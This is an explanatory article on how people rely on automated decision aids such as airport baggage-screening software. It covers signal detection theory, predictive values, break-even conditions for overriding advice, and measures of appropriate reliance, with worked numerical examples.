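# Human reliance on automated decision aids under uncertainty

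## What a decision aid asks of its user

An automated decision aid gives a person advice, a diagnosis or an alarm but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include collision warnings in cars and programs that mark possible tumours on a scan or recommend an action to an official. Research on how people use these aids goes back to the 1970s and belongs mostly to human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines. The aids are sometimes wrong, usually without any outward sign, so users have to judge how far to trust them in each case.

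In airport security, for example, software analyses the X-ray image of each cabin bag and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive. A screener then decides, at many airports within 15 seconds, whether to pass the bag or send it for a second inspection. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 112 working screeners who used a simulated version of this software, with error rates similar to those of equipment in service. The software framed 48 of 64 explosives (75%) and put frames on 32 of the 470 bags that held no explosive (7%). Overall, it was right on 91% of the bags.

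A screener who passes a bag because the software has drawn no frame is assuming that the software seldom misses explosives in bags like this one, and that only explosives matter. In the test, 16 bombs had no frame. The software also looked only for explosives. In one version of the test, every gun and knife was in an unframed bag, so 80 of the 454 unframed bags contained something forbidden.

Some airports send every framed bag straight to the second inspection. At those airports the software is a decision aid only for unframed bags, because nobody weighs its alarm on a framed bag before acting on it.

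### Reliability, reliance, misuse and disuse

An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right, and a reliability figure holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Reliance means acting on the aid's output instead of one's own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field its terms for the two errors in reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting an aid that would have helped. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which they found often occurred because designers had set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition was.

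*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines misuse and disuse by a standard of rational choice. A person misuses an aid by relying on it when ignoring it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss, and disuses it by ignoring it when relying on it would be better. Read as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, this standard depends on what the person could expect at the time, not on the outcome. Recent work on AI often uses the outcome instead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a usage in which over-reliance is any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance is any rejection of a correct one. A doctor who has nothing else to go on and follows a program that is right 95% of the time makes the best decision open to her, yet this scoring will record over-reliance one time in twenty. Such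 scores are easy to compute, but some of the errors they count are unavoidable.

The same problem affects one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe. Students looked at slides of military terrain for about three quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, after seeing the output of a detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, and the researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. But anyone who gives the detector's output any weight will err more often when it is wrong, even the best possible user. Their evidence of disuse is stronger. In companion experiments, students saw the detector's output only after giving their own answers, and then chose whether their answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria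 coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Trusting a decision aid is different from relying on it, though people often infer trust from reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. To trust an agent, human or machine, is to expect it to help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on the aid.

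The screeners' average trust in the software was about 3 on a seven-point scale and hardly differed between groups that had seen different kinds of false alarm, yet one group went along with wrong alarms less often than the others. Huegli and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which stated trust and compliance correlated only weakly.

Lee and See group the information that trust can rest on into performance (what the aid has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A screener who has watched the software catch test bombs for a year knows about its performance. The screener could not learn from that record that its makers designed it to detect explosives and not knives, which is knowledge of its purpose.

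How well a user's trust fits an aid depends partly on calibration, or how closely the user's estimate of the aid's reliability matches its actual reliability. It also depends on discrimination, the user's ability to tell when the aid is right and when it is wrong. Lee and See's nearest terms to discrimination are resolution, how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, whether the user trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole.

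A user can be well calibrated, knowing how often an aid is right overall, yet unable to discriminate between its right and wrong advice. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger point out in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that several countries introduced explosives detection so that passengers could leave electronic devices in their bags, which made the images harder for screeners. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software also did worse on such bags: it was right on 98% of plain bags and 66% of bags full of electronics, and there were three plain bags for every crowded one. Its overall reliability would be 90%. A screener who assumed 90% for every bag would be correct on average but would not know which bags to recheck. A colleague who knew that the software did worse on electronics could spend her checking time on those bags, where about a third of the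 verdicts were wrong. Without some such ability to discriminate, a user cannot do better than always accepting the advice or always ignoring it, whichever works better.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid's recommendation. It separates what people lose by following recommendations too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. These two losses need different remedies. Publishing an aid's error rate might correct how often users follow it, but it wouldn't help them identify the bad recommendations.

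### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Much of the research uses signal detection theory, which began in the study of the senses, to describe aids and their users. In the theory, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) summarize it in *Beyond detection rate*, each case yields some amount of evidence that a signal, such as a bomb, is present. Cases with a signal tend to yield more evidence than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The decision maker therefore needs a response criterion, the amount of evidence above which the answer is "yes". A "yes" is a hit when the signal is there and a false alarm when it is not. A "no" is a miss when the signal is there and a correct rejection when it is not.

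Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two kinds of case lie on the scale of evidence:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. A d' of zero means the decision maker cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The airport software, with 75% hits and 7% false alarms, has a d' of 0.67 + 1.48, or about 2.15. An aid with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d' of 3.29.

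The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill because it mixes sensitivity with the criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this point about people who watch for rare events over long periods and catch fewer of them as time passes. They may be getting worse at detecting the events, or they may be demanding more evidence before responding. False alarms help separate the two explanations because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion goes up. The same check applies to people who use decision aids. A baggage screener who flags more bags after she starts using the software will catch more bombs even if she is no better at telling bombs from laptops.

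### What an alarm is worth

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe how often an aid raises an alarm when a condition is present and when it is absent. The user, however, has to judge from the aid's output whether the condition is present. The probability that an alarm is correct is called the positive predictive value, and the probability that the absence of an alarm is correct is called the negative predictive value. Both depend on the base rate, which is the proportion of all cases in which the condition is present.

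Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate this with an airport officer whose aid has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, at an airport where 1% of bags contain a threat. Take 10,000 bags. A hundred contain threats, and the aid sounds for 95 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and it sounds for 495 of those. Of 590 alarms, 95 are right, or about 16%. The aid stays silent on 9,410 bags and is right about 9,405 of them, or 99.95%. One aid with one pair of error rates therefore calls for two very different levels of trust. Researchers accordingly distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from trust in silence, which is not acting when it does not sound. (Some authors call the latter "reliance", in a narrower sense than the one above.)

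A designer can make a larger share of alarms correct by raising the criterion for an alarm, but the aid will then miss more events. The table varies only the criterion, with that aid's sensitivity and the 1% base rate held constant.

| Criterion for an alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 6% | 99.99% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 16% | 99.95% |
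| High | 80% | 0.7% | 53% | 99.8% |

Nearly half the alarms are false even at the strict setting, which misses a fifth of the threats. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) found the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from a sensitive system will be false. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because at a 1% base rate a broken device that never sounds is right 99% of the time.

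In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) varied the quality of the software used by 122 screeners and found that the screeners complied less as the predictive value of its alarms fell. When only 30% of alarms were right and the false alarm rate was 20%, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

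An alarm's predictive value is the probability that the alarm is correct, but whether to act on it also depends on the consequences of checking and of missing a threat. Du and colleagues leave these consequences aside and conclude that their officer need check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. That cannot be right, because the officer does not know which 16 contain threats, and a random 16 would contain only two or three of them. The officer should open all 100 bags if a check takes a few minutes and a missed bomb would destroy an aircraft, but none if the threat is trivial and the check is expensive. In general, a check is worth making when the probability of a threat, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. The paper's "optimal" rates of reliance also come from matching behaviour to probability, so they deserve little weight as a benchmark.

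In the paper's experiment, sixty participants steered simulated drones while a detector searched the drones' photographs for people. When the weaker of two detectors raised no alarm, participants who knew its predictive values didn't check the photographs 84% of the time, against 38% for those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. Compliance with alarms did not differ reliably between the groups, so information that changed participants' trust in the absence of an alarm left their trust in alarms roughly the same.

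### Chance and missing knowledge

Some uncertainty is due to chance and remains however much the user learns. The rest comes from missing knowledge, and more information would reduce it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. A grey sky only sometimes brings rain, and for her that is chance. If she has just moved to the city, she also does not know how often grey skies bring rain there, but she would learn this over a few months.

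How much a second check helps depends on whether the fact in question is already settled. The contents of a bag are fixed before it reaches the scanner, so opening it removes the doubt, though this takes time. When a program estimates whether a patient will fall ill within five years, no further check can fully remove the doubt. The user can follow the best available advice and still find that it was wrong, so a single failure is weak evidence that following it was a mistake.

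Users may also not know how reliable the aid is. They learn this only slowly from experience, because each outcome is partly luck. For example, an aid that is right 60% of the time will still get at least eight of ten cases right about one time in six. When a kind of case is unfamiliar, users also do not know whether the reliability measured on ordinary cases applies to it.

Probability analysis can establish the best result a user could reach with a given aid and a given amount of her own information, but it involves no actual users, so it cannot show how far short of that result they fall. Controlled experiments can measure this shortfall because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong and can change one condition at a time. However, they need many targets. In the test by Huegli and colleagues, 24% of bags contained a prohibited article, compared with 2% to 4% at real checkpoints,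 even after airports insert artificial threats. If 2% of bags held explosives, the software's alarms would be right about 18% of the time, compared with 60% in the test.

Records of aids in daily use reflect real base rates and real stakes, but they often omit what the aid missed, because people may not have looked further when it gave no alert. Surveys measure attitudes, which are an uncertain guide to behaviour because trust and reliance are only loosely related. Accident investigations can trace how a mistaken belief about an aid led to harm in a single case. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the days when the same belief did no harm.

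## When weighing advice beats always accepting or always ignoring it

A user can weigh an aid's advice case by case, always accept it, or always ignore it. Weighing takes effort, so it is worth doing only if it leads to better decisions than both alternatives. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used elementary probability to work out when it does. They were writing about the advisory software of the 1980s, including expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning), but their argument applies to any aid that is sometimes wrong.

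### Accepting advice at random

In their first case, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user knows the aid makes mistakes, so she thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them. She cannot tell good advice from bad, which means that the half she accepts is no better than the half she rejects. After rejecting a recommendation she has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Her overall accuracy is

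0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

At 55%, she does worse than the aid and also worse than she would have done without it.

Someone who accepts advice at random gets an average of the aid's accuracy and her own, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. Her accuracy would therefore be 65% even if rejecting advice took no time. The further drop to 55% comes entirely from the lost time. Lehner and colleagues chose the 40% figure for illustration. If that figure is right, she has to accept two thirds of the advice just to do as well as she would alone.

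One objection they expected was that people wouldn't reject so much advice from an aid they knew was better than they were. They replied that people are unlikely to hand their decisions to a fallible algorithm even when they know it has a better record. The students described earlier support this reply, since most of them bet on their own answers after learning that a detector had done far better.

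Another objection was that time spent on rejected advice isn't wasted. An expert system can list the rules it applied, and the list may help the user solve the problem even if she disagrees with the conclusion. Lehner and colleagues answered that a designer could supply such information without any recommendation, so its benefits aren't a reason to give advice. They added that a partial analysis that might be wrong is a kind of advice, which the user must accept, ignore or weigh. This is correct, although a partial analysis may be much easier to check than a verdict, since a screener can often see that the object inside a red frame is a hairdryer.

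Their answer to the third objection, that a user is more likely to accept good advice than bad, is the weakest. They held that we should assume this objection is wrong unless we have strong reasons to believe it, because it implies that the weaker problem solver can outperform the stronger one before doing any work on the problem. But people can often check an answer they could not have found, as in a crossword. A user may also have information that the aid lacks, such as what a patient mentioned on the way in. And she can be better than chance at spotting bad advice while still being less accurate than the aid, as their own next example shows.

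### Users who can tell good advice from bad

Suppose the same user now accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. In 1,000 cases the aid is right 700 times, and she accepts 490 of those recommendations. She rejects the other 210, along with 210 of the 300 wrong ones, and has to solve those 420 problems herself. At 40% accuracy she gets 168 of them right, for a total of 658 correct answers, or 66%. Lehner and colleagues considered this improvement more than enough to justify the effort of evaluating and rejecting advice. That is true compared with working alone, but she would get 70% right by accepting every recommendation.

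In their next case, the aid is less accurate, but the user is better at telling right advice from wrong. The aid is right 55% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Her accuracy is 68%, which is higher than the aid's 55% and the 60% she achieves unaided.

The last of these cases concerns a user who knows her own abilities better than the aid's. She judges whether she can solve each problem before seeing any advice, and this judgement is correct 70% of the time. If she thinks she can, she works alone. Otherwise, she accepts the aid's recommendation, which is again right 70% of the time. Lehner and colleagues assumed that her initial judgement takes no time and that the aid is equally likely to be right whether or not she would be. She then gets 42% of all problems right by working alone, 12.6% by accepting correct advice she did not need, and 19.6%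 by accepting correct advice she did need. The total is 74.2%, more than she or the aid could achieve alone.

The rise from 66% to 74.2% is due entirely to removing the time penalty in the last case, so it does not show that knowing oneself is better than knowing the aid. If the user who accepted 70% of right and 30% of wrong advice had kept her 60% accuracy after rejecting advice, she would also have scored 74.2%. A user who can decide early whether to consult the aid therefore has an advantage over one who studies the advice, rejects it and starts again.

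### The break-even condition

The equation behind these examples yields a general rule. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy and *u* the user's accuracy after she rejects its advice. Let *a* be the share of right advice she accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts. Her accuracy is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*pu* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)*u*

Always accepting would give her *p*. Compared with that, rejecting advice helps when the advice was wrong and she finds the right answer, which happens in (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)*u* of all cases. It hurts when the advice was right and she gets the answer wrong, in (1 − *a*)*p*(1 − *u*) of cases. Weighing the advice beats always accepting it only if the first number is larger, that is, if

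(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *u*)/*u*]

The left side is her probability of rejecting wrong advice divided by her probability of rejecting right advice. Weighing advice beats always accepting it only if this ratio exceeds the right side. In the example with 66% accuracy, her ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the right side is 3.5, so she does worse than if she accepted all advice. Without the time penalty, the right side falls to about 1.6, and she does better by weighing the advice.

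The table gives the minimum for aids and users of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the aid | User right 40% of the time after rejecting | User right 60% | User right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 148.5 | 66.0 | 42.4 |

More accurate aids are harder to improve on by overruling them, because less of their advice is wrong. Suppose the user who rejects 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice, and is right 60% of the time afterwards, has an aid that is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the aid gives 50 wrong recommendations. She rejects 35 of them and corrects 21. She also rejects 285 of the 950 right ones and gets 114 of those cases wrong. Her accuracy is 85.7%, more than nine points below the aid's, although with the same skill she improved on the 70% aid by four points. To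 match the aid's accuracy while still rejecting 70% of the wrong advice, she could reject no more than about 5.5% of the right advice.

Users also gain less from weighing the advice of a more accurate aid. Even a user who rejected all the wrong advice and none of the right advice would raise accuracy only from 95% to 98% with the stronger aid, compared with 70% to 88% with the weaker one.

Time pressure makes weighing advice less worthwhile even if the user remains equally good at spotting bad advice, because she is less accurate after rejecting it. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and hurrying lowers the user's accuracy after rejection from 60% to 40%. To do better than always accepting, she must then be more than 13.5 times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice, up from 6 times. Hurrying would probably also make her worse at spotting bad advice.

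The condition treats all errors as equally serious, which is often wrong. If the errors a user corrects are each ten times as serious as the errors she introduces, the minimum is a tenth as large. For an aid that is right 95% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time after rejecting its advice, it falls from 12.7 to about 1.3.

When the user working alone is better than the aid, the policy to beat is ignoring it. If weighing the advice costs no time, she gains from it when

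*a*/*b* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*u*/(1 − *u*)]

so now she has to be sufficiently likelier to accept right advice than wrong. For the 55% aid and the 60% user, the minimum is only about 1.2. An aid slightly worse than its user can therefore be worth consulting, provided she has some idea of when it works.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Lehner and colleagues treat rejection as setting the advice aside and solving the problem from scratch, so a user who rejects right advice may still reach the right answer. In many settings, however, there are only two possible answers, so rejecting one means giving the other. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. An override is then correct exactly when the advice is wrong. The user beats the aid only if more than half of her overrides are correct, so the minimum ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 2.3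 for an aid that is 70% accurate and 19 for one that is 95% accurate.

An aid's accuracy limits how often a user can usefully disagree with it. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes ten errors in 100 cases. A user who overrides it 20 times can correct at most ten errors and must introduce at least ten new ones, so she cannot be more accurate than the aid. Schoeffer and colleagues show that to have any chance of improving on the aid, a user has to accept more than 80% of its advice if it is 90% accurate, and more than 40% if it is 70% accurate.

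Accepting advice about as often as it is right is ideal for a user who can identify every error, but a mistake for one who can't identify any. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe a widely accepted standard that if a system is accurate 80% of the time, the expert should follow it in around 80% of cases. In a yes-or-no task, a user who followed this standard but couldn't identify any errors would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if she accepted all the advice.

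Schoeffer and colleagues also used data from published experiments to count correct and wrong overrides. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the aid was right about 67% of the time, and participants who saw static explanations overrode it in 14% of cases. These overrides were correct in 4.1% of all cases and wrong in 10.0%. Participants rejected about 13% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice, so their overrides were no better than random, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. In a second experiment, the aid was right only 57% of the time, and participants did slightly better than it. When they saw no explanations, they overrode it correctly in 21.4% of cases and wrongly in 19.0%.

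Small wins like this should be interpreted cautiously because luck can produce them. Suppose a 70% accurate aid gives ten recommendations, three of them wrong, and a user accepts seven at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that she will outscore the aid 18% of the time. With 100 recommendations from a 60% accurate aid, a user who accepts 95 at random still has a 31% chance of outscoring it. A user who nearly always agrees with an aid can therefore appear to improve on it even if she cannot spot its errors.

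### When user and aid make the same mistakes

So far, the user has been assumed equally likely to solve a problem whether the aid is right or wrong. But real users and aids often learn from the same sources and find the same cases hard. Lehner and colleagues considered an extreme version of this overlap, in which the 70% aid solves every case the 60% user would solve, plus some others, so the user is wrong whenever the aid is. They calculated that a user who accepted 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice would score 67%. They compared this with 68% for the independent case (a slip for the 66% they had given earlier), called the effect small, and left shared errors out of the rest of their analysis.

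The comparison is faulty because the 66% figure assumes that the user's accuracy drops to 40% after she rejects advice, while the 67% figure assumes that it stays at 60%. If it stays at 60%, shared errors reduce her overall accuracy from 74.2% to 67%. If it drops to 40%, they reduce her overall accuracy from 66% to 61%. The first reduction matters more because it takes her from above the aid's own 70% accuracy to below it.

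In less extreme cases, whether weighing advice is best depends on how often the user is right when the aid is wrong. Only this rate varies in the table. Her overall accuracy stays at 60%, and she always accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The last column shows her accuracy if she accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice.

| User's accuracy where the aid is wrong | Her accuracy with the aid | With perfect discrimination |
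|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent errors) | 74.2% | 88% |
| 30% | 70.6% | 79% |
| 20% | 69.4% | 76% |
| 0% (fully shared errors) | 67.0% | 70% |

In the bottom row, even a user who could spot every error could only match the aid, because she would have no better answer to offer. Knowing that advice is wrong does her no good in these cases unless she can also pass the problem to somebody else. (In a yes-or-no task it would give her the answer, but there a user who makes the same mistakes as the aid would have trouble spotting them in the first place.)

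Lehner and colleagues suggested that designing aids to mimic human experts may be misguided, since such aids will tend to err where the experts do. The corrected figures make this point considerably stronger than they thought. The figures also mean that the accuracy of an aid and the accuracy of its user, measured separately, are not enough to determine whether the two will work well together. That also depends on how the user does on the cases the aid gets wrong.

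### Two sources of loss

In an experiment, researchers can compare users' results with the best they could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes this comparison using a person's own answer, the aid's answer and the final decision. It measures how often the decision follows the aid (the reliance level) only in cases where the two answers differ, because when they agree, the decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid.

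The framework then compares the person with an ideal decision maker who knows how often the person and the aid are each right in each kind of case. If she can't look at individual cases, she does best by always accepting the advice or always ignoring it, whichever is better overall. Her expected score is then the rational baseline. If she can look at each case and both answers before choosing, her expected score is the rational benchmark. The gap between the two scores is the most that anyone can gain by weighing the advice.

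An invented example shows how the framework divides a user's losses. Suppose a user and an aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The aid is right on 45 of the 50 ordinary cases but only 15 of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the aid gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. If the user follows the aid on the ordinary cases and their own judgment on the unusual ones, they get 45 + 35 = 80 right, which is the benchmark. The right reliance level is therefore 50%, because the user follows the aid in half of the cases.

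Now suppose the user follows the aid 70 times, on 40 ordinary cases and 30 unusual ones. She can expect to get 60 cases right, no more than if she had always followed it. An ideal decision maker who also had to follow the aid 70 times would do so on all 50 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones, and would get 72 right. The user's reliance loss is the 8 cases lost by following the aid too often (from 80 to 72), and her discrimination loss is the 12 lost by following it on the wrong cases (from 72 to 60). The framework expresses these losses as shares of the possible gain of 20, which gives 40% and 60%.

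Its creators reanalysed three experiments in this way. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The aid was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by considering their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the aid. In every condition, participants did worse than if they had always followed it. Those who had seen the aid's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who had seen heat maps marking important words, but about the same reliance loss. This is puzzling, since a single accuracy figure cannot show which reviews the aid has misjudged.

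The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from the American law school admission test and an aid about as accurate as the participants. People and the aid together did better than either alone. The original paper suggested that explanations brought no further improvement because they made people rely on the aid too much. According to the reanalysis, participants did follow the aid too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

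In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the aid's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The original study found no clear difference in performance. In the reanalysis, those who had predicted first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall use of the aid closer to the right level without helping them tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

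These results depend on how well the researchers could estimate the benchmark. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, they cannot measure how often the aid is right on cases of exactly the same kind. The main analysis used an upper bound that in effect assumes the ideal decision maker knows the answer to each case, so it exaggerates what a real person could have gained. A second estimate, which grouped similar cases together, supported the same conclusions. The finding that discrimination losses were larger than reliance losses in the law school test is therefore more certain than the size of the discrimination losses.

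The method also requires the answers people gave before seeing any advice, and it covers only choices between two answers, so it does not apply to a doctor who settles on a dose between her own and the program's. Signal detection models, which the next section covers, allow users to combine evidence in this graded way.

### What counts as appropriate reliance

Most recent research on AI advice defines appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers who use this definition judge users by information the users did not have, as the first section explained, and can misdiagnose why users make errors. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user overrides five of its right answers and two of its wrong ones. She gets 87 cases right. Of her 13 errors, eight come from accepting wrong advice and five from rejecting right advice,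 so by this definition her main fault is over-reliance. Yet she would have got 90 right by accepting all the advice. Unless she can learn to recognise the aid's errors, encouraging her to question it more will probably make her less accurate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes a contradiction in published work. Teams that do worse than the aid alone appear to rely on it too little, but a count of their errors suggests that they rely on it too much. The paper instead defines appropriate reliance as following the aid as often as an ideal decision maker with the same information would. A person can meet this standard and still follow the aid on the wrong cases, so the framework reports the resulting loss separately, as discrimination loss. It measures losses in points or money. If the person and the aid are both guessing, every level of reliance does equally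 well, and none should be called an error.

Research on trust had drawn a similar distinction much earlier. Lee and See credit Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) with the idea of resolution, or how finely trust varies with an aid's capability. That capability can change from moment to moment, for instance with weather or traffic. In terms of the break-even condition, a user whose trust never changes has no basis for rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, later proposed displays to help operators match their trust to what a system can do.

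All of these measures depend on eventually knowing the right answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that this can be impossible for judgements such as whom to hire, or may take years and many similar cases. They propose examining how the user reasoned instead. They treat over-reliance as a form of base rate neglect, the common mistake of judging a case by the evidence at hand and ignoring how rare the condition is. A user who hears that a system detects 95% of frauds and concludes that a flagged claim is 95% likely to be fraudulent has made this mistake, even if the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

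That standard suits aids that raise alarms but is less suited to others. A program that reports a 16% probability of fraud may already have accounted for the base rate, in which case a user who lowers the figure because fraud is rare counts the base rate twice. To reason correctly, she needs to know what went into the number, and an interface can show this even before anyone knows whether the advice was right.

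## How close people come to the best use of an aid in detection tasks

In a detection task, a person decides from uncertain evidence whether a signal is present. If she has an aid, she can weigh its answer against the strength of her own evidence. Researchers can use her sensitivity (d') and the aid's to calculate the best score the two could reach together. Experimenters have compared real users with this kind of ideal since the 1970s. Most of the recent comparisons come from the psychologists Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley and their colleagues.

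### The contingent criterion model

The usual account of how a person should use a yes-or-no aid is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. The user gets the aid's answer first, then examines the case and compares her own evidence with a response criterion that depends on that answer. She requires less evidence to answer "yes" after a "yes" from the aid, and more after a "no".

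The model also specifies how far she should adjust. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, she should answer "yes" when her own evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a case without one, where

β = [1 − p(signal given the aid's answer)] / p(signal given the aid's answer)

An aid with a d' of 3 and a neutral criterion is right on 93.3% of cases with a signal and 93.3% of cases without one. If half of all cases contain a signal, the probability of a signal after a "yes" from the aid is 0.933, and β is about 0.07. After a "no", β is about 14. In both cases, the user should agree with the aid unless her own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than about 14 to 1.

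Her own sensitivity determines how often she sees evidence that strong. The natural logarithm of β divided by her d' gives how far the criterion should be from the neutral point, in standard deviations. For a user with a d' of 2, the criterion should be 1.32 below neutral after a "yes" from the aid and 1.32 above it after a "no". She will then override 1% of the aid's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 25 of the aid's 67 errors and introduces nearly 10 new ones, so she gets 949 right, compared with 841 on her own and 933 for the aid alone. She is about 37 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, well above the ratio of 14 that she needs to improve on an aid this accurate.

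The formula also applies when signals are rare. The airport officer in the first section had an aid whose alarms were right only 16% of the time, because only 1% of bags held a threat. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, her β should be about 5 after an alarm, so she should still want evidence that points clearly to a threat. After silence it should be about 1,900. If a miss is 100 times as serious as a false alarm, the two values fall to about 0.05 and 19, but the second is still 361 times the first. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) points out that how much people should adjust β between an alarm and silence depends only on how good the aid is, not on how serious the errors are.

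The model assumes that the aid's answer changes the user's criterion but not her ability to see the signal. But people may look more carefully after an alarm, which would make them more sensitive. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) that hinted at this.

### Other ways to combine two opinions

Some aids report how strong their evidence is. The best use of such an aid is to average its evidence with one's own, giving each a weight in proportion to its d'. Writing d'h for the human's sensitivity and d'a for the aid's, the result of this optimal weighting is

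d' = √(d'h² + d'a²)

For a person at 2 and an aid at 3, that is about 3.6. This assumes that the two sets of evidence vary independently.

A yes-or-no answer carries less information because it hides whether the aid's evidence was overwhelming or barely sufficient. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible result with such an aid for many pairs of sensitivities and found a formula that fits the results closely:

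d' = √(d'h² + d'a² − 0.3 d'h d'a)

For the same person and aid, this formula gives about 3.35, which is slightly too high. Working through the contingent criterion model step by step, as in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, gives 3.27.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared these two ideals with five simpler or less efficient rules that people might follow. The table applies all seven to the person at 2 and the aid at 3, with neutral criteria and signals in half of the cases.

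| Rule | d' | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting of both sets of evidence | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| Equal weighting of both sets of evidence | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Contingent criterion, ideal settings | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Answer "no" only if both would | 3.09 | 88.7% |
| The better party decides | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Probability matching: side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | 92.7% |
| Coin flip: side with the aid in 50% of disagreements | 2.42 | 88.7% |

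Probability matching is a habit people show in guessing games. If a light turns red 93% of the time, many people guess red about 93% of the time, although they would win more often by guessing red every time. Someone who treats an aid that is right 93% of the time this way overrides it in a random 7% of the cases where they disagree.

The order changes slightly if the rules are ranked by correct answers instead of d'. A team that answers "yes" whenever either member would has a higher d' than the aid alone but makes many more errors, because it repeats every false alarm that either member makes. Its d' measures how well the pair could do if they also became stricter about answering "yes".

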